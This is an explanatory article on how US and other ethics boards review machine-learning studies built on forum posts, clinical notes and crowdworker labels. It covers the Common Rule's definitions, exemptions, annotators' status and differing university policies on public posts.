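# Ethics review of machine-learning studies that use human-generated data

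## What ethics boards are and how a data study reaches them

An ethics board is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. The board can approve a study, require changes or stop it. Americans call it an institutional review board, or IRB.

Machine-learning researchers, unlike doctors who run drug trials, often don't know that they will face an ethics board. They build models from human-generated data, which is text, images or records that people produced, usually for some purpose other than the study. Examples include forum posts, chat transcripts and clinical notes. Research on data first collected for another purpose is called secondary use. The people behind the data rarely meet the researchers and may never hear of the study. Whether they count as research subjects depends on rules written mostly with medical experiments in mind.

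### From Nuremberg to the Common Rule

The modern rules grew out of abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 set standards for judging the physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and many later codes copied it. In the United States, the decisive scandal was the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. The press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later, Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people.

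The commission met for four days at the Smithsonian's Belmont Conference Center in 1976, continued deliberating for years, and published the Belmont Report in April 1979. The report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online in full, is based on three principles.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who can't fully do so, such as young children. It is the basis for informed consent, which the commission considered valid only if the person has enough information, understands it and agrees freely. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm, maximise likely benefits and minimise likely harms. A review committee applies it by weighing the probability and size of the benefits and harms. The commission counted legal, social and economic harm as well as injury and distress, which matters for studies that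 involve no physical procedures. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from the results, so it governs the choice of subjects. At Tuskegee, disadvantaged Black men bore the whole burden of research into a disease that affected people of every class and race.

Most of the commission's examples are patients, prisoners and children, people whom a researcher would treat or recruit. In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy for social experimentation and left the problem to a successor body. The principles therefore have to be interpreted broadly to cover text that strangers wrote for each other. Boards do interpret them this way. The IRB at Teachers College, Columbia University, for example, calls all three "essential benchmarks" in writing about social media research.

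The Belmont Report sets out principles, but the binding text is the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects. HHS and 15 other departments and agencies adopted it in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), and it stayed almost unchanged until 2017. Over those years, health research moved away from meeting subjects and towards analysing stored data and tissue. The 2017 revision, in force since 21 January 2019, was meant to address this shift. It added exemptions for secondary use and a form of "broad consent", by which a person agrees in advance to a described range of later studies. The Common Rule is Subpart A of the HHS regulations, and further subparts protect pregnant women and newborns, prisoners, and children.

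Another revision may be coming. HHS's regulatory agenda includes a plan to widen the exemptions for some low-risk studies and make it easier to change approved studies in small ways, according to בליזובסקי (2026) in *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם*, published on the Israeli science site Hayadan. As of October 2026, the plan had no full rule text, so it was not yet clear which studies it would exempt.

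### Who sits on a board

HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the codified text of the Common Rule, requires an IRB to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no personal or close-family tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

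The members together must have the expertise to judge the research their institution commonly does, but the rule doesn't specifically require a member who understands data or software. A board without one may invite an expert, who can advise but not vote.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) oversees about 2,300 institutional review boards (IRBs) in the country, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Most belong to universities. Federal inspectors visit few of them. One HHS agency, for example, aims for three or four routine inspections a year.

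No one at an institution can overrule its IRB's refusal to approve a study, but officials may block a study that the board has approved. The board can also suspend a study that breaks its conditions or that has led to unexpected serious harm.

Committees in other countries don't all have this power. Switzerland's Human Research Act gives it to cantonal ethics committees, which must authorise a study before it begins. The Act covers research on identifiable health data as well as experiments. In Germany, the professional code for physicians requires them to seek a committee's advice before research on people or on data traceable to them, but the advice generally isn't binding outside drug and device trials. The Common Rule still applies to research abroad that the US government funds, though the head of the funding agency may accept local procedures that protect subjects at least as well.

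### The questions, in order

A US board works through a sequence of questions, which are set out as flow charts in *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts* from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the rule. The order matters because an early answer can make all the later questions unnecessary. The charts simplify the regulation, and HHS cautions users to consult the full text before making a final decision.

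The board first asks whether the project is research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The rule excludes four kinds of work by name:

- journalism and scholarship about particular individuals, such as biography or oral history
- public health surveillance
- work for a criminal justice agency that the law authorises solely for criminal justice purposes
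- authorised national security operations

A project that isn't research leaves the process here, and the team needs nothing further from the IRB.

If the project is research, the board asks whether it involves human subjects. It does if a researcher interacts or intervenes with a living person to get information, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information about one. A team that only downloads existing text can meet only the second condition, so the answer for data studies depends on whether the information is "identifiable" and "private". If neither condition is met, the project gets a not-human-subjects determination. The Common Rule then requires no review or consent, and no board follows the project afterwards. Privacy law, hospital policy or a website's terms of use may still constrain the team.

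The CITI Program, which trains researchers and board members, treats these first two questions as the threshold questions for all internet research. It adds that boards look at how a team gets its data, whether the team deals with anyone directly, whether the material identifies people, and what could follow from disclosure or misuse. They don't treat internet research as a single category.

The next question in the charts is whether HHS conducts or supports the research. If it does neither, the HHS regulations don't cover the research, though an institution may choose to apply them anyway.

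An exempt study involves human subjects, but the Common Rule frees it from most requirements. The eight categories of exemption cover, among other things, ordinary classroom research, many surveys and taste tests. The fourth category, which matters most here, covers secondary use of identifiable private information without consent if the study meets at least one of four conditions. The first three are that (1) the information is publicly available, (2) the researcher records it in a form that doesn't readily reveal who the people are and undertakes not to contact or re-identify them, or (3) the use already falls under the federal health privacy rules. The last condition concerns certain government data.

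A study is exempt only if everything it does with human subjects fits an exempt category. If a study pools several data sources and its use of one is not exempt, the board must review the whole study.

The rule doesn't say who decides that a study is exempt. OHRP's *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* recommend that researchers not decide alone, because they have an interest in the answer. But an institution may, for example, let a researcher fill in a yes-or-no checklist, file it and start work the same day. Some exemptions require a "limited review", in which the IRB checks a few points, usually the protection of privacy and confidentiality. Apart from any limited review, an exempt project goes ahead without full approval or the consent procedure the rule requires for other studies.

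The remaining studies need review, and the board must decide at which level. In expedited review, the chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, can handle the study without a meeting. To qualify, a study must present no more than minimal risk (roughly, the risk of daily life or a routine check-up) and must fall into a category on a federal list. That list, HHS's *Expedited Review* (1998), predates social media but can cover text studies, since it includes research on records collected for treatment or other non-research purposes, and research on language, communication and social behaviour. It excludes studies in which identifying people could stigmatise them or damage their job prospects or reputation, unless safeguards reduce the privacy risk to minimal.

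The 1998 list includes a warning that a study isn't low-risk merely because it appears there. Under the revised Common Rule, however, a listed study may go through expedited review unless the reviewer finds more than minimal risk, and a reviewer who does must record the reasons. An expedited reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it, at a meeting where a majority of members are present, including a non-scientist. Approval at such a meeting requires the votes of a majority of those attending.

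At either level, reviewers apply the same criteria, including whether the researchers have minimized risks, whether the expected benefits and knowledge justify the remaining risks, and whether the study protects subjects' privacy. If the board rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond.

The last question is consent. By default, the researcher must obtain each subject's informed consent in advance, whatever level of review the study gets. For secondary use of data, broad consent can replace informed consent. If the researcher has neither, the board may grant a waiver of consent, which lets the study proceed without asking the subjects, provided it poses minimal risk and meets some further conditions.

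The board normally reviews an approved study again at least once a year. This isn't required for studies that qualified for expedited review or have only data analysis left. A study of stored text is almost entirely data analysis from the start, so the board may well review it only once. Researchers must still get approval before they change the approved plan.

### What a machine-learning study does with text

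A machine-learning study that uses human-generated data usually begins by collecting it. Researchers may scrape web pages, using a program that visits them one after another and saves what it finds, or a platform or hospital may give them an export of its records. Forum posts usually come with usernames, dates and the threads around them, and clinical notes with names, record numbers and appointment times, unless someone removes these first.

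The team then labels the material, because training a model to recognise something requires examples marked with the correct answer. Clinicians, students or paid online workers may read and label each text. This is slow, so teams often use existing information as the label instead, such as the forum where a post appeared or the diagnosis code on a patient's record. The labels can themselves be sensitive, because they may attach a diagnosis to a person who never stated one.

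In training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Teams commonly start from a general language model, already trained on a huge body of text, and adapt it to the task. They hold back part of the data to test whether the model works on new text.

Finally, the team may release the data, the model or both. Other researchers need these to check the results and build on them. But once strangers have copies, the team can't recall them or control how they are used. A model can also sometimes reproduce passages from its training text.

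This order of events fits poorly with a review system built for medical experiments. In a drug trial, the main danger arises while the researcher works with the subject, and the board can monitor it. A machine-learning study may involve no such contact, and much of its risk comes at release, possibly long after the board's only review. Some boards ask about release in advance. Teachers College, for example, expects researchers to explain how they will keep the risk of re-identification low, particularly when they share a dataset for others to reuse.

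In a hypothetical study, a university team scrapes 200,000 posts from an open depression forum, adds 50,000 clinical notes from a hospital, and trains a model to flag signs of depression in text. Forum members wrote the posts themselves, mostly for one another. Clinicians wrote the notes, and the patients described in them may never have read them. The team contacts none of these people. It then releases the model and the posts, but not the notes.

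## When building a model counts as research on human subjects

The Common Rule applies to a model-building project only if the project is research and the people whose data it uses are human subjects. The rule's definitions of both terms were written for investigators who set out to learn about people, while a machine-learning team often just wants to build a tool that works.

### Is it research?

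The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including "research development, testing, and evaluation", designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). Training a model is nearly always systematic, but whether it meets the rest of the definition is harder to judge because the rule never defines "generalizable". A reasonable reading is knowledge meant to hold beyond the particular people or place in the study. A study designed to produce such knowledge is research even if it fails.

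Publication doesn't determine whether a project is research. HHS guidance on quality improvement in hospitals points out that people publish accounts of plenty of work that isn't research, and that a project can be research even if nobody plans to publish it.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own records to predict which patients will miss appointments, and only its own schedulers will use it. This may be research if the hospital introduces the model partly to gather scientific evidence of how well it works, because a newly trained model is untested. The guidance's examples of projects that fall outside the rule involve practices already shown to work. In one, a radiology clinic enters radiation doses from patients' records into a database and later checks whether over-exposures have fallen, which requires neither review nor consent. In another, hospitals adopt a procedure to reduce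 prescription errors. The status of the scheduling model depends on whether the hospital measures its accuracy to run its clinics or to establish evidence, and the day-to-day work can look the same in either case.

Misjudging whether a project counts as research on human subjects can lead to penalties. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, describe a team that had doctors follow a checklist of commonly accepted steps when inserting catheters in intensive care. The checklist saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months. Federal agencies decided that the project was research, and the team faced penalties because it hadn't obtained consent from every patient and practitioner.

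The fullest official attempt to apply these definitions to machine learning is *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, a nonbinding opinion that answers ten questions. SACHRP, the committee that advised the US health secretary on human-subjects research from 2003 until March 2025, approved it in October 2022.

Some people had argued that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm isn't research, because the aim is a working algorithm and not generalizable knowledge. SACHRP accepted this if the team would apply the algorithm only to the original dataset. The committee compared building a tool for a broader community, or for "data not-yet-collected", to developing a diagnostic test. Developers of such a test also have to try it on some of the people it is meant for, and regulators treat that as research. SACHRP wanted the same degree of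 oversight for both.

Read literally, this also covers the appointment model, because next month's patients aren't in the original dataset. Hardly anyone trains a model just to run it on records they already have, so SACHRP's exception is very small. The quality-improvement guidance leaves much more room for internal projects, so a hospital's board could defend either answer on whether the appointment model is research. A model meant for other hospitals is clearly research, and so is the depression model in the hypothetical study, which the team intends to release.

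The exclusion for journalism and scholarship covers work that focuses "directly on the specific individuals about whom the information is collected", as a biography does. It doesn't cover training a model on 200,000 posts, because that work doesn't focus on specific individuals.

### Is anyone a subject?

A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" doing research gets information in one of two ways. The first is through contact, when the investigator gets information or biological samples from the person by "intervention or interaction" and then studies them or puts them to some other use. In the HHS text, intervention includes physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and manipulating someone's surroundings for research, while interaction includes any communication. Information obtained through contact doesn't have to be private or identifiable, so even an anonymous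 survey can have human subjects.

A study can also involve human subjects without any contact, if the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information". Information is private, roughly, if a person can reasonably expect nobody to observe it or make it public, and identifiable if the investigator can readily tell whose it is. The person must also be alive, so training a model on nineteenth-century letters involves no human subjects.

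The words "about whom" have caused trouble. A team that scrapes a million photographs from websites to train face-analysis software could argue that it is studying faces in general and has no interest in anyone pictured, so the photographs aren't "about" the people in them.

SACHRP rejected this argument. It noted that laboratory staff who collect test results to work out the normal range for a blood value aren't interested in any one person's result either, but the "about whom" wording still applies. In the committee's view, the rule was never meant to make boards ask whether identifiable private information is "about" the person it identifies, and asking would needlessly complicate exemption decisions. A shorter version of the opinion from July 2022, which HHS also keeps online, simply called such people human subjects. The committee added the examples of the faces and the laboratory in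 October.

This answer doesn't by itself make the people in the photographs human subjects. Their pictures must also be private, and a picture on an open website may well not be. SACHRP rejected one reason for skipping review, but the privacy requirement leaves a much broader one.

The argument continues. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) summarises a workshop at which Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, presented borderline cases. In one, investigators hold identifiable records, remove the identifying details and feed the rest to an AI tool. They have handled identifiable private information, but they might say that the study isn't "about" any person. Jenkins thought that boards probably don't treat such cases consistently. She also described a team that uses records someone else has already de-identified to train an algorithm to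 predict how much people eat while watching television. The team may think that it is only training an algorithm and that the study has no human subjects.

Relabelling an existing dataset can change whether a study counts as research on human subjects. For example, if annotators mark the nouns and verbs in an archive of forum posts under usernames, their labels describe sentences. Marking which writers seem depressed instead produces a health claim about each writer that may never have existed before. The word "generates", which the last revision added to the definition of a human subject, seems to fit this second project. SACHRP approved of the addition because combining datasets can identify people whom no single dataset identifies.

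But the information the team generates must itself be identifiable and private, and it is unclear whether a guess based on public posts is private. Under the rule, private information "includes" behaviour that people expect nobody to observe and facts that they provide for a specific purpose, such as those in a medical record. An inferred diagnosis is neither, but the word "includes" may mean that the list is incomplete. SACHRP raised a related concern that researchers could infer so much about unnamed people that they would in effect be studying "virtual subjects". No regulation would apply, even though the work would not differ meaningfully from research on identifiable data.

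SACHRP concluded that many AI studies are "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data they use. Exemptions trade some individual control for the common good of new knowledge, and the committee thought this approach "not necessarily wrong". But it objected that HHS had designed the exemptions before large-scale data analysis was common, and that AI researchers now rely on them for work nobody had in mind. People might not have posted online had they known how researchers would use their posts. Patients have even less choice, since they can't get care without a record. The committee saw little "wiggle room" for a board that wants to apply the rule more widely, and asked the health secretary to reconsider the definitions of "private" and "identifiable", which have not changed.

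### The argument that the definition misses the harm

Metcalf and Crawford wrote while HHS was still working on the current rule. Their objection is more fundamental than a dispute over borderline cases, and it rests on three premises.

The rule on human-subjects research is designed to address harm at the point where research directly involves a person. In a drug trial, that is when someone takes a pill. In data science, the closest equivalent is data collection, but the analysis happens separately, and other people may repeat it for years.

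The second is that when researchers have no contact with the people they study, the rule depends on the kind of data and treats data that are already public as harmless. Metcalf and Crawford regard this as the central mistake. It assumes that risk depends on what researchers obtain and how, not on what they do with it afterwards.

The last premise is that data science exists to extract new knowledge from old data. Data scientists combine records that reveal little on their own and infer things that nobody disclosed, so much of the harm arises during the analysis. If these premises are right, a study can be about people and endanger them without counting as human-subjects research.

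Metcalf and Crawford's examples vary in strength. In one, New York City's taxi commission released data in 2013 on 173 million rides, with the drivers' medallion numbers disguised. People soon undid the disguise and could work out any driver's annual income. Others used the data to predict the home addresses of strip-club customers, and to guess which drivers were devout Muslims based on when they stopped work. The case is good evidence that innocuous-looking data can expose people, but weaker evidence about the Common Rule, because the commission was releasing records, not doing research, and one of the analysts worked for a private company. Metcalf and Crawford also concede that better disguising might have made the drivers much harder to identify.

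In another case, researchers in 2016 compared the locations of street art by Banksy, who keeps his real name secret, with addresses linked to a man whom the *Daily Mail* had named as the artist. They found the addresses in sources such as electoral rolls, and also looked into his wife's former homes. In an ethical note, they said that they respected the man's privacy and had therefore used only public data. An ethics board had reviewed the study, so the definition of a human subject didn't keep it from review. Metcalf and Crawford suspect that the board approved it because the data were public.

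The Facebook "emotional contagion" study, published in 2014, supports them best. Facebook altered the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds, and Jeff Hancock, a Cornell researcher, helped to analyse the results. According to the editor who handled the paper, Cornell's board approved Hancock's part because the data already existed. No independent board appears to have reviewed the experiment that produced them. People were manipulated for a study, yet under the definition the university's board had almost nothing to examine. But any harm came from the manipulation, not from inference, so the case bears more on the first premise than on the third.

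The best argument against counting inference from public records as research on human subjects is that the definition would then cover too much. Reporters, biographers and contemporary historians routinely combine public facts about living people and draw conclusions that those people would dislike. The *Daily Mail* had named its candidate for Banksy before the researchers did, and no ethics board reviews newspapers. The same rule would also cover an economist using a published table of incomes, or a student counting surnames in a phone book. Bassett and O'Riordan argued in 2002, in an article that Metcalf and Crawford cite, that internet research studies cultural texts and so belongs with history and biography, outside the research rules. A 2014 report from the US National Academies similarly recommended treating work on large public datasets as not involving human subjects if anyone could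 get the data, the people described had no reasonable belief that the data revealed private behaviour, and the investigators had no contact with them.

A wide definition can also protect people whose possible wrongdoing a study investigates. Social scientists objected to early drafts of the Common Rule partly because of a field study of racial discrimination in housing that involved interviewing landlords. Researchers may be unable to do this kind of work if landlords must first consent. A wide definition also gives review boards more work. At the 2024 OHRP workshop, Eric Mah of the University of California, San Diego warned of "mission creep" for boards that are already overburdened.

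The reply works against anyone who wants to count every study of data about people as human-subjects research. It is weaker against Metcalf and Crawford, who say that an entirely new definition may be unnecessary and ask instead for review that considers how researchers will use the data. The rule already excludes journalism and history by name, so widening the definition need not bring them in. The reply also leaves their second premise intact, since the taxi data show that public data can still harm people. But Metcalf and Crawford don't establish that changing the definition of a human subject is the best way to address this. HHS partly met such concerns. Its 2015 draft would have excluded most research on public data from the rule altogether, while the final version made secondary use of publicly available information an exemption. The practical difference for researchers may be slight,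 since exempt studies get little scrutiny.

### Paid annotators

The team recruits, instructs and pays the people who label training data, unlike the people who wrote it. Because of this contact, it no longer matters whether the information is private. Many labelers are crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. On a quick reading of the rule, all labelers are human subjects, because the team interacts with them and uses what they produce.

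In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) argue that most crowdworkers are not human subjects. A worker's status depends on whether the researchers analyse information about the worker or information that merely comes from the worker. A worker who tags the verbs in a sentence supplies information about the sentence. The team also holds some facts about the worker, such as payment details, but it draws no general conclusions from them.

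The same task can therefore involve human subjects in one study and not in another. If workers write questions about a passage and the team uses them to train a model that answers questions, the workers are assisting the research team and are not its subjects. In an experiment that Kaushik ran with other colleagues, one group of workers wrote five questions per passage and was paid 15 cents for each. Another group saw the same passages but had to write questions that an existing model would get wrong, and earned a further 15 cents for each success. These workers were human subjects because the researchers compared the two sets of questions to learn how the set-up affected the workers' behaviour.

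Kaushik and colleagues defend the distinction with an argument from symmetry. Some teams have paid crowdworkers to highlight the words that justify a label, while others have done the highlighting themselves. Because the activity is the same, they argue, either both the researchers and the workers are subjects or neither group is. Researchers who label their own data aren't experimenting on themselves, so the workers aren't subjects either. And if supplying useful information to a research team were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory assistant would absurdly count as one.

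This conflicts less than it seems to with SACHRP's view that boards shouldn't ask what information is "about". SACHRP was dealing with identifiable private information, and with researchers who wanted to disregard the people in the data because the study had a general aim. Kaushik and colleagues agree that a general aim makes no difference. A blood-pressure reading is about the patient even when the researcher wants to know about a whole population. They ask what the information describes, and a tag marking a word as a verb doesn't describe the person who typed it.

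The distinction is harder to apply when labels are matters of opinion. A worker's judgement of whether a joke is offensive reflects their own views as well as the joke. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, note that the line between objective and subjective labelling is often unclear, and that workers' backgrounds can affect the resulting dataset. If a team then analyses how women and men label differently, it is studying its annotators.

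Review boards disagree about what counts as research on human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues quote the board at Whittier College, which says that interviews about "things, products, or policies rather than people", such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may fall outside the definition. Loyola University's board counts a study as human-subjects research if the researcher will publish the data and the methods involve interacting with participants. A team that paid people to tag verbs and published the tags could probably skip review at Whittier but not at Loyola.

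Machine-learning papers rarely mention ethics review. Shmueli et al. (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, found 703 papers using crowdworkers at three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, and only 14 of them described a board's approval or exemption. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that, among papers that used crowdworkers, 10% at NeurIPS and 5% at ICLR, both machine-learning conferences, reported review, against 72% of psychology papers from one publisher. Part of the gap is legitimate, because psychologists mostly study the workers' behaviour and machine-learning teams mostly have them judge a model's output. But the gap remains when Hawkins and Mittelstadt count only studies of behaviour, with 10 of 22 papers at NeurIPS and none of 9 at ICLR reporting review, against 73% in psychology. The conference numbers are small, and a team may get approval without mentioning it,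 but the definition of human-subjects research can't explain the difference on its own.

Workers who aren't subjects can still come to harm. In one project, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies so that researchers could train it to behave better. Shmueli et al. list common tasks that put workers at risk, and argue that the rule didn't anticipate crowdsourcing platforms. Kaushik and colleagues would leave the protection of workers who aren't subjects to employment and workplace-safety rules. But Hawkins and Mittelstadt cite estimates that Mechanical Turk workers average about $3 an hour, often without an employment contract, so many of them may have very little protection without an ethics board.

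The distinction also creates a loophole. One team pays workers to write questions, trains a model on them and releases the dataset with code numbers in place of the workers' names. It hasn't studied the workers, so it may not need review. A second team downloads the dataset and uses the code numbers to study the workers. Geva and colleagues did this with several such datasets. They showed that models trained on some workers' questions did poorly on other workers' questions, and trained a model to tell which worker had written a given text. They had no contact with the workers and didn't have their names, so they may not have needed review either. If one team had done both parts, a board would have examined how it treated the workers.

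Kaushik and colleagues would close this gap by adding "releases" to the contact part of the definition, so that it covers an investigator who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. That wouldn't stop a single team from splitting its work into two applications and releasing nothing in between, so they also suggest that boards judge a whole series of related studies together. They acknowledge that this is difficult because machine-learning researchers often collect the data first and think of the questions later.

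## When online posts count as public

For a team that only collects existing posts, whether the Common Rule applies often depends on the word "private".

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines private information to include information about behaviour "in a context in which an individual can reasonably expect" not to be observed or recorded, and information "provided for specific purposes by an individual" who can reasonably expect that it won't become public. Neither part depends on how sensitive the information is, so a post about a suicide attempt on an open page is no more private than a post there about football.

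### Two routes out of review

A board can excuse a study of public posts in two ways. It can decide that the posts aren't private, so the study has no human subjects. Or it can apply the exemption for private information that is "publicly available", at section 46.104(d)(4)(i) of the HHS regulations.

Information can be both private and publicly available, because the definition of private information concerns what the person could expect, while the exemption for publicly available information concerns whether other people can get it. Suppose a thief posts a clinic's records online. The patients could reasonably expect the clinic to keep them confidential, so the records are still private information, even though anyone can download them. Read literally, the exemption would let a researcher use them without consent. The rule doesn't define "publicly available", so a board could interpret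 the term more narrowly.

For ordinary posts, the categories "exempt" and "not human-subjects research" overlap so much that a board can switch between them. UMass Amherst used to treat research on such posts as exempt, out of caution, and now considers most of it not to be human-subjects research. The choice matters mainly when a team does more than study the posts, such as messaging the people who wrote them, because an exempt study can then lose its exemption.

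Boards have had little federal guidance. OHRP (2014) acknowledged in a webinar that the regulations don't mention internet research and that it had no formal written guidance on the subject. *Considerations and Recommendations concerning Internet Research and Human Subjects Research Regulations* (2013), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the health secretary, treats information that people post intentionally as public unless the law or the site's privacy policy or terms indicate that it is private. Under this standard, whoever drafts a website's terms partly decides whether its posts count as public.

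Researchers have often compared open websites to a public park, where they can watch people without much controversy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* warns that the comparison may not hold online. People in a park can usually see who is nearby, and their conversations don't leave a searchable record.

### One project, five institutions

Universities have filled the gap with their own conflicting guidance. The table below applies five institutions' guidance to the depression posts in the hypothetical study, first on an open forum and then in a private group with 5,000 members. The documents are the University of Pennsylvania's *Use of Social Media as a Research Activity*, the University of Maine's *Using Social Media for Research Purposes*, the College of Charleston's *Guidance on Research using Social Networking Sites*, UMass Amherst's policy and, from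 Singapore, Nanyang Technological University's *Use of Social Media Data in Research*.

| Institution | Open forum | Private group of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | No review | Application required; usually exempt, with consent recommended |
| University of Maine | No review, unless disclosure could put the writers at risk | Review required |
| UMass Amherst | Usually no review, unless the site's terms are restrictive | Approval required |
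| College of Charleston | Expedited or full review likely, because of the topic | Expedited or full review likely, because of the topic |
| Nanyang Technological University | No review if writers use pseudonyms and the team publishes nothing traceable, though the topic or the scraping may change this | Expedited review, after asking the platform owner's permission |

The open forum clearly passes only at Pennsylvania, which still refers researchers to the ethics guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers, a scholarly society. The hypothetical team would not meet Nanyang's condition because it plans to release the posts themselves.

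Maine considers a post public only if people can read it without an account. Charleston disregards a log-in requirement if any adult can open an account and the site has many users. Maine's test is easier to apply, but it can give odd results. If a platform began to require accounts, millions of old posts would stop being public, even though the people who wrote them had changed nothing.

Charleston also considers group size, and sees no expectation of privacy in a private Facebook group with thousands of members. UMass Amherst and Maine treat a group that requires membership as private, whatever its size. Charleston's view has some merit, since nobody can know 5,000 people well enough to trust them, but members of a large support group may be relying on a moderator to keep outsiders out. Charleston partly recognises this, because it counts a page as open to "public observation" only if people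 can see it without a moderator's special permission.

UMass Amherst treats restrictive terms of service as enough to create an expectation of privacy. This follows SACHRP's position, but terms of service are a poor guide to what users expect. One company may forbid scraping to protect its business, and another may allow it in a clause that few people read. Relying on the terms also gives a platform some control over who studies it.

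Pseudonyms can count either for or against review. Charleston lists posts under an anonymous username among those whose writers may expect privacy. Nanyang treats Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms, as usually non-identifiable, and therefore as needing less review. (A pseudonym may not hide much, since a search engine can often find the source of a quoted post.)

Policies differ most on sites where people use their real names. Nanyang counts X among these sites and requires full board review for studies that involve "scraping content off social media" without consent. The same sentence also mentions extracting private data, so the rule may not cover all scraping. If it does, downloading public X posts without consent requires full board review in Singapore but no application in Philadelphia.

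Charleston and Nanyang also consider the topic, which is not part of the federal definition of private information. This is a reasonable way to protect people, but the institutions are assessing risk when they treat the topic as a question of privacy. UMass Amherst acknowledges that the field has no consensus on whether such research needs oversight, and that its board relies partly on members' "own sense of ethical conduct".

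### The argument from publicity

Most studies that use public posts rely on a short argument. *Care is not care if it isn't person‐centred*, a 2021 study of tweets about health care, gives a typical version: Twitter is a public platform, and people consent to third-party use when they sign up. Leaving sign-up terms aside, the argument has four premises:

1. The writer chose to put the text where any stranger can read it.
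2. Someone who does this can't reasonably expect that nobody will read, record or repeat it.
3. Information is private only if the person could reasonably expect one of those things.
4. A researcher who copies and analyses the text does nothing that other readers may not do.

The first three premises are enough to show that the Common Rule doesn't apply. To show that the study wrongs nobody, a researcher also needs the fourth. It is the weakest, because strangers who are free to read posts on a depression forum rarely read 200,000 of them and attach a diagnosis to each.

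The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why using public posts in research might violate privacy. In Nissenbaum's view, every setting has norms about who may pass what information to whom, and on what terms. Breaking those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. A member of a support forum who describes a bad week to other members is following the forum's norms. Moving the post into a training set changes both its audience and its purpose.

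Coffin (2025), who works at a commercial IRB, draws on this theory in *Ethical Considerations for the Use of Social Media* to argue that researchers should treat users' posts as private even when anyone can read them. This is less demanding than it may sound, since researchers would mainly have to remove identifying details where possible, store the data securely and discard what the study doesn't need.

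The theory is harder to apply than a log-in test because someone has to find out what the norms are, and people may disagree about them on a forum read by patients, relatives, students and the merely curious. The federal definition refers to the "context" of behaviour and to information given for "specific purposes", which leaves some room for the theory. But information given for specific purposes must also be something the person could reasonably expect to stay out of public view, and that is hard to argue for an open page.

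Amy Bruckman, a computer scientist, suggested in 2002 that people who post online are like amateur artists whose work is "semi-published". This comparison can favour naming them, because an artist may want credit. In *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) summarise Bruckman's concern that lax review can harm individuals and disrupt communities, while strict review may drive researchers to avoid ethics boards altogether.

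### What users expect

Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users through Amazon Mechanical Turk in July 2016. Of the 368 people who gave valid answers, 268 mainly used public accounts, and the analysis covered only them. In this group, 61.2% hadn't known that researchers use tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers shouldn't be able to use them without permission. Pennekamp and colleagues cite the survey as evidence against treating public data as exempt from ethical concern.

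The more detailed results show less opposition. Only 27% of respondents would be uncomfortable if a study used one of their tweets, and 48.5% if it used their entire Twitter history. If a university researcher asked to use a tweet, 53.4% would agree, 13.8% would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. Like Bruckman's artists, 18.3% would want their username beside a quotation, though 58.2% would not.

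Relatively few respondents were uncomfortable with the scale and automation typical of machine-learning studies. About 21% would be uncomfortable if researchers analysed their tweet along with millions of others, compared with 47% if it was one of a few dozen. Discomfort was 17% if only a computer program read the tweet and 37% if a person did. But 67% would be uncomfortable if nobody told them about the study, and 64% if it used a tweet they had since deleted. A team that scrapes posts and never returns to the site can easily use deleted tweets and leave the people who wrote them unaware of the study.

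The respondents were paid online workers, nearly all in the United States, answering questions about hypothetical studies. A British survey also found that people accepted some uses of their posts but set conditions. Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2017), in *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research*, report that 84% of Twitter users had little or no concern about university research on their posts, while about half were quite or very concerned about government or commercial research. Just under 80% expected researchers to ask before publishing their posts. Users' concern depended heavily on who was doing the research, which fits Nissenbaum's theory better than a simple division between public and private.

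Neither survey was about a depression forum. Pennekamp and colleagues cite other work in which users accepted monitoring depression across a population far more readily than assessing individuals. The hypothetical team's model flags individual texts, so it is closer to the individual assessment that users disliked.

These survey results don't show that tweets are private under the Common Rule, because its definition of private information depends on what people can *reasonably* expect. Someone may be surprised that researchers read tweets and still know that strangers do. The surveys are stronger evidence against the idea that posting, or accepting a site's terms, amounts to consent to research.

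### What a consent rule would cost

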